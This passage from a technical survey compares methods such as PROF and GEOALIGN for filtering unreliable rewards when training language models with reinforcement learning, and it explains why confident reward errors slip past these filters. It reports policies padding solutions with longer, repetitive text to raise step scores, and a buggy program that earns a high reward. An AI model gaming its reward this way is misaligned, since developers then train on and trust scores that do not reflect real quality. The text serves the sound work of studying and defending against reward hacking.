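where $r_t$ is the score of step $t$, and $s$ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the solution has only one step or too many, and λ sets the size of that penalty. PROF keeps the right answers with the highest $c$. It thins out the wrong answers either at random or by dropping those with the best step scores, and it keeps the two groups as equal in number as possible, as PODS does with pass/fail rewards.

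The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.2 | 49.9 | 23.6 |
| Step scores added to the reward | 35.3 | 47.3 | 15.7 |
| PROF, wrong answers thinned at random | 40.2 | 50.6 | 25.4 |
| PROF, both groups filtered by step score | 39.6 | 51.7 | 22.7 |

The same step scores that helped as a filter did harm when Ye and colleagues added them to the reward, because the policy began writing longer and more repetitive solutions, which raised its average step score. In PROF, padding can help a solution pass the filter, but a wrong answer is still not rewarded. With a smaller and weaker step-level model, PROF still reached 51.0% on Qwen 7B.

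PROF generates more solutions than it trains on, which could explain part of its lead. A test with RAFT++, a method that learns only from right answers, controls for this by generating eight solutions per problem both with and without PROF. RAFT++ scored 37.8% without filtering and 39.3% when PROF kept four of the eight. Random filtering that kept right and wrong answers balanced was only slightly better than ordinary GRPO, so the step scores contributed to the improvement.

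The filter detects faulty reasoning with only moderate accuracy. Discarding the half of the correct solutions with the lowest consistency scores removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% expected from discarding a random half. By these figures, the filter also removed about 44% of the sound solutions, and 18% of the solutions that remained were still flawed. Claude found flaws in 6% of correct solutions after training with PROF and in 8% after training with GRPO.

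### Agreement with the rest of the batch

GEOALIGN, the method of Zhou, Ling and colleagues, identifies responses that would push training in an unusual direction. For every two responses to the same prompt that received different rewards, it subtracts the policy's internal representation of the lower-scored response from that of the higher-scored one. The difference is a supposed direction of improvement. A small network is retrained for up to 50 steps on each batch to distinguish these directions from their opposites, which makes most of them point in a similar direction.

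The method then averages the directions $v$ across the batch, giving more weight to pairs with a larger reward gap. Each pair's deviation is one minus the cosine of its angle to this consensus $v_0$, and a response's total is the sum over all its pairs:

$$D(y) = \sum_{\text{pairs with } y} \big(1 - \cos(v, v_0)\big)$$

GEOALIGN replaces the few responses with extreme totals with copies of other responses to the same prompt. It picks these other responses using the rule from PF-PPO's BR filter.

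GEOALIGN scored higher than BR, BW and PODS in both mathematics and dialogue, but its gain depends on the replacement threshold. In mathematics, on the smaller model, it scored 40.44 at the chosen threshold and between 39.53 and 39.93 at four others, compared with 39.81 for GRPO. When Zhou, Ling and colleagues instead trained more often on the flagged responses, the score fell only to 39.71, so those responses may not have done much harm.

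They also inserted reward errors and found that the erroneous responses tended to have high totals. With pass/fail rewards, this may be partly because a response with a rare reward belongs to more pairs. If one of 16 answers is marked correct, it belongs to 15 pairs, while each of the others belongs to only one. If all pairs deviate equally, its total is 15 times as high as any other answer's. This is true whether the answer is a wrong one whose reward was flipped or a real success on a hard problem. If GEOALIGN replaced a real success with a wrong answer, all 16 rewards would be equal and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

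When Zhou, Ling and colleagues used the average deviation per pair, which removes the effect of how many pairs a response belongs to, the mathematics score dropped to 39.48. The dialogue result is better evidence that the direction matters, because graded rewards rarely tie and every response belongs to about the same number of pairs.

### Discarding, down-weighting, replacing and referring

A method can also try to replace the rewards it flags as unreliable with better ones. Hahami and colleagues mention a method that uses a reward model's uncertainty to send hard cases to a stronger language model for judging.

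To compare the four treatments, suppose a reward model scores 1,000 responses and is uncertain about 200 of them. Its scores are wrong for 60 of those 200 and for 40 of the other 800. A stronger judge would be wrong about 20 of those 200.

| Treatment of the 200 | Responses in the update | Wrong rewards | Share of influence from wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Discard | 800 | 40 | 5% |
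| Give half weight | 1,000 | 100, of which 60 at half weight | 7.8% |
| Replace with random copies of the others | 1,000, of which 200 are copies | about 50 | 5% |
| Refer to the stronger judge | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

Discarding uses the least computation because it also reduces the work of the update. Replacing uses as much computation as training on everything but adds no new information. Down-weighting keeps some of the information in the uncertain responses, and is the best choice when the weights match the true error rates. Referral keeps all 1,000 responses and corrects two-thirds of the errors among the uncertain ones. If the judge uses ten times as much computation per response as the reward model, referral triples the computation needed for scoring. The judge must also be more accurate than the reward model on the uncertain responses, which is hard to establish for tasks without tests.

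The methods also differ in what they need besides the rewards, and in what happens when the policy moves away from familiar responses.

| Method | What it needs | Errors it can catch | Weakness as the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several reward models | Extra training and memory | Those on which the models disagree | The models may make the same mistake on new responses |
| AdvPO | The reward model's training data | Those on responses unlike that data | New responses may look familiar in the reward model's representation |
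| UARM | Ratings and a held-out set | Those on responses whose ratings are hard to predict | The promised coverage no longer holds |
| SignCert-PO | Only the reward model's last layer | Those in close calls within a group | If the whole group shifts together, nothing stands out |
| PROF | A checker and a step-level model | Right answers with visibly bad steps | The step scores become less reliable |
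| GEOALIGN | Only the policy's representations | Those that are rare and unlike the rest of the batch | A common error becomes part of the consensus |

PROF's results with Llama may be an example of this weakness. The step-level model came from the Qwen family, and filtering both correct and wrong answers by its scores did worse than GRPO on Llama, though it helped both Qwen policies. Randomly removing some of the wrong answers, which relies less on the step scores, still helped on Llama.

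Ono and colleagues compared uncertainty penalties with SignCert-PO, and Zhou, Ling and colleagues compared GEOALIGN with PF-PPO and PODS. Neither study included the other's method or PROF, and they used different tasks and models, so their results can't be combined into one ranking. UARM's weights can't be ranked either, because there is no policy-training result for them.

### Why confident errors escape

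Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, states the assumption behind the uncertainty methods as a formula. In tests on grid worlds and simulated robots, Singha measured disagreement between value networks, $\sigma_m$, and between simulated annotators, $\sigma_h$. The method assumes that the average size of the reward's error is at most

$$f(\sigma_m, \sigma_h)$$

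where $f$ rises with both kinds of disagreement. If every network and every annotator makes the same mistake, both are zero and the error can still be large. Ono and colleagues cite an earlier finding of this kind, in which policies exploited misleading features that all the reward models in an ensemble rewarded.

Conformal intervals have the same gap. Intervals that contain the true rating for 90% of responses can still miss it for every neatly written program with a certain bug, as long as such programs make up less than a tenth of the data. Pan and colleagues prove that coverage also holds for individual responses as the amount of calibration data grows without limit, but only if the predicted quantiles approach the true ones, which rules out a lasting bias.

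The early-bracket program, which put the parenthesis before the decimal point and still got a high reward, would probably pass most of these filters. Reward models trained on the same comparisons would probably agree on its score. SignCert-PO would treat its advantage as robust if the program stood out mainly for its neatness, and GEOALIGN would not treat it as unusual if neat programs had high rewards throughout the batch. A step-level model might also miss the bug. A filter that sends uncertain cases to a stronger judge would not send this program, because the reward model was not uncertain about it.

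In the example with 1,000 responses, all 40 confident errors remain under every treatment. If they share a feature that the policy can reproduce, they can do more harm than the 60 uncertain errors. To find them, a developer has to check some responses however certain their rewards appear. A random sample of 200 responses would contain about eight of the confident errors, and if the responses are code, running the tests on that sample would expose them.
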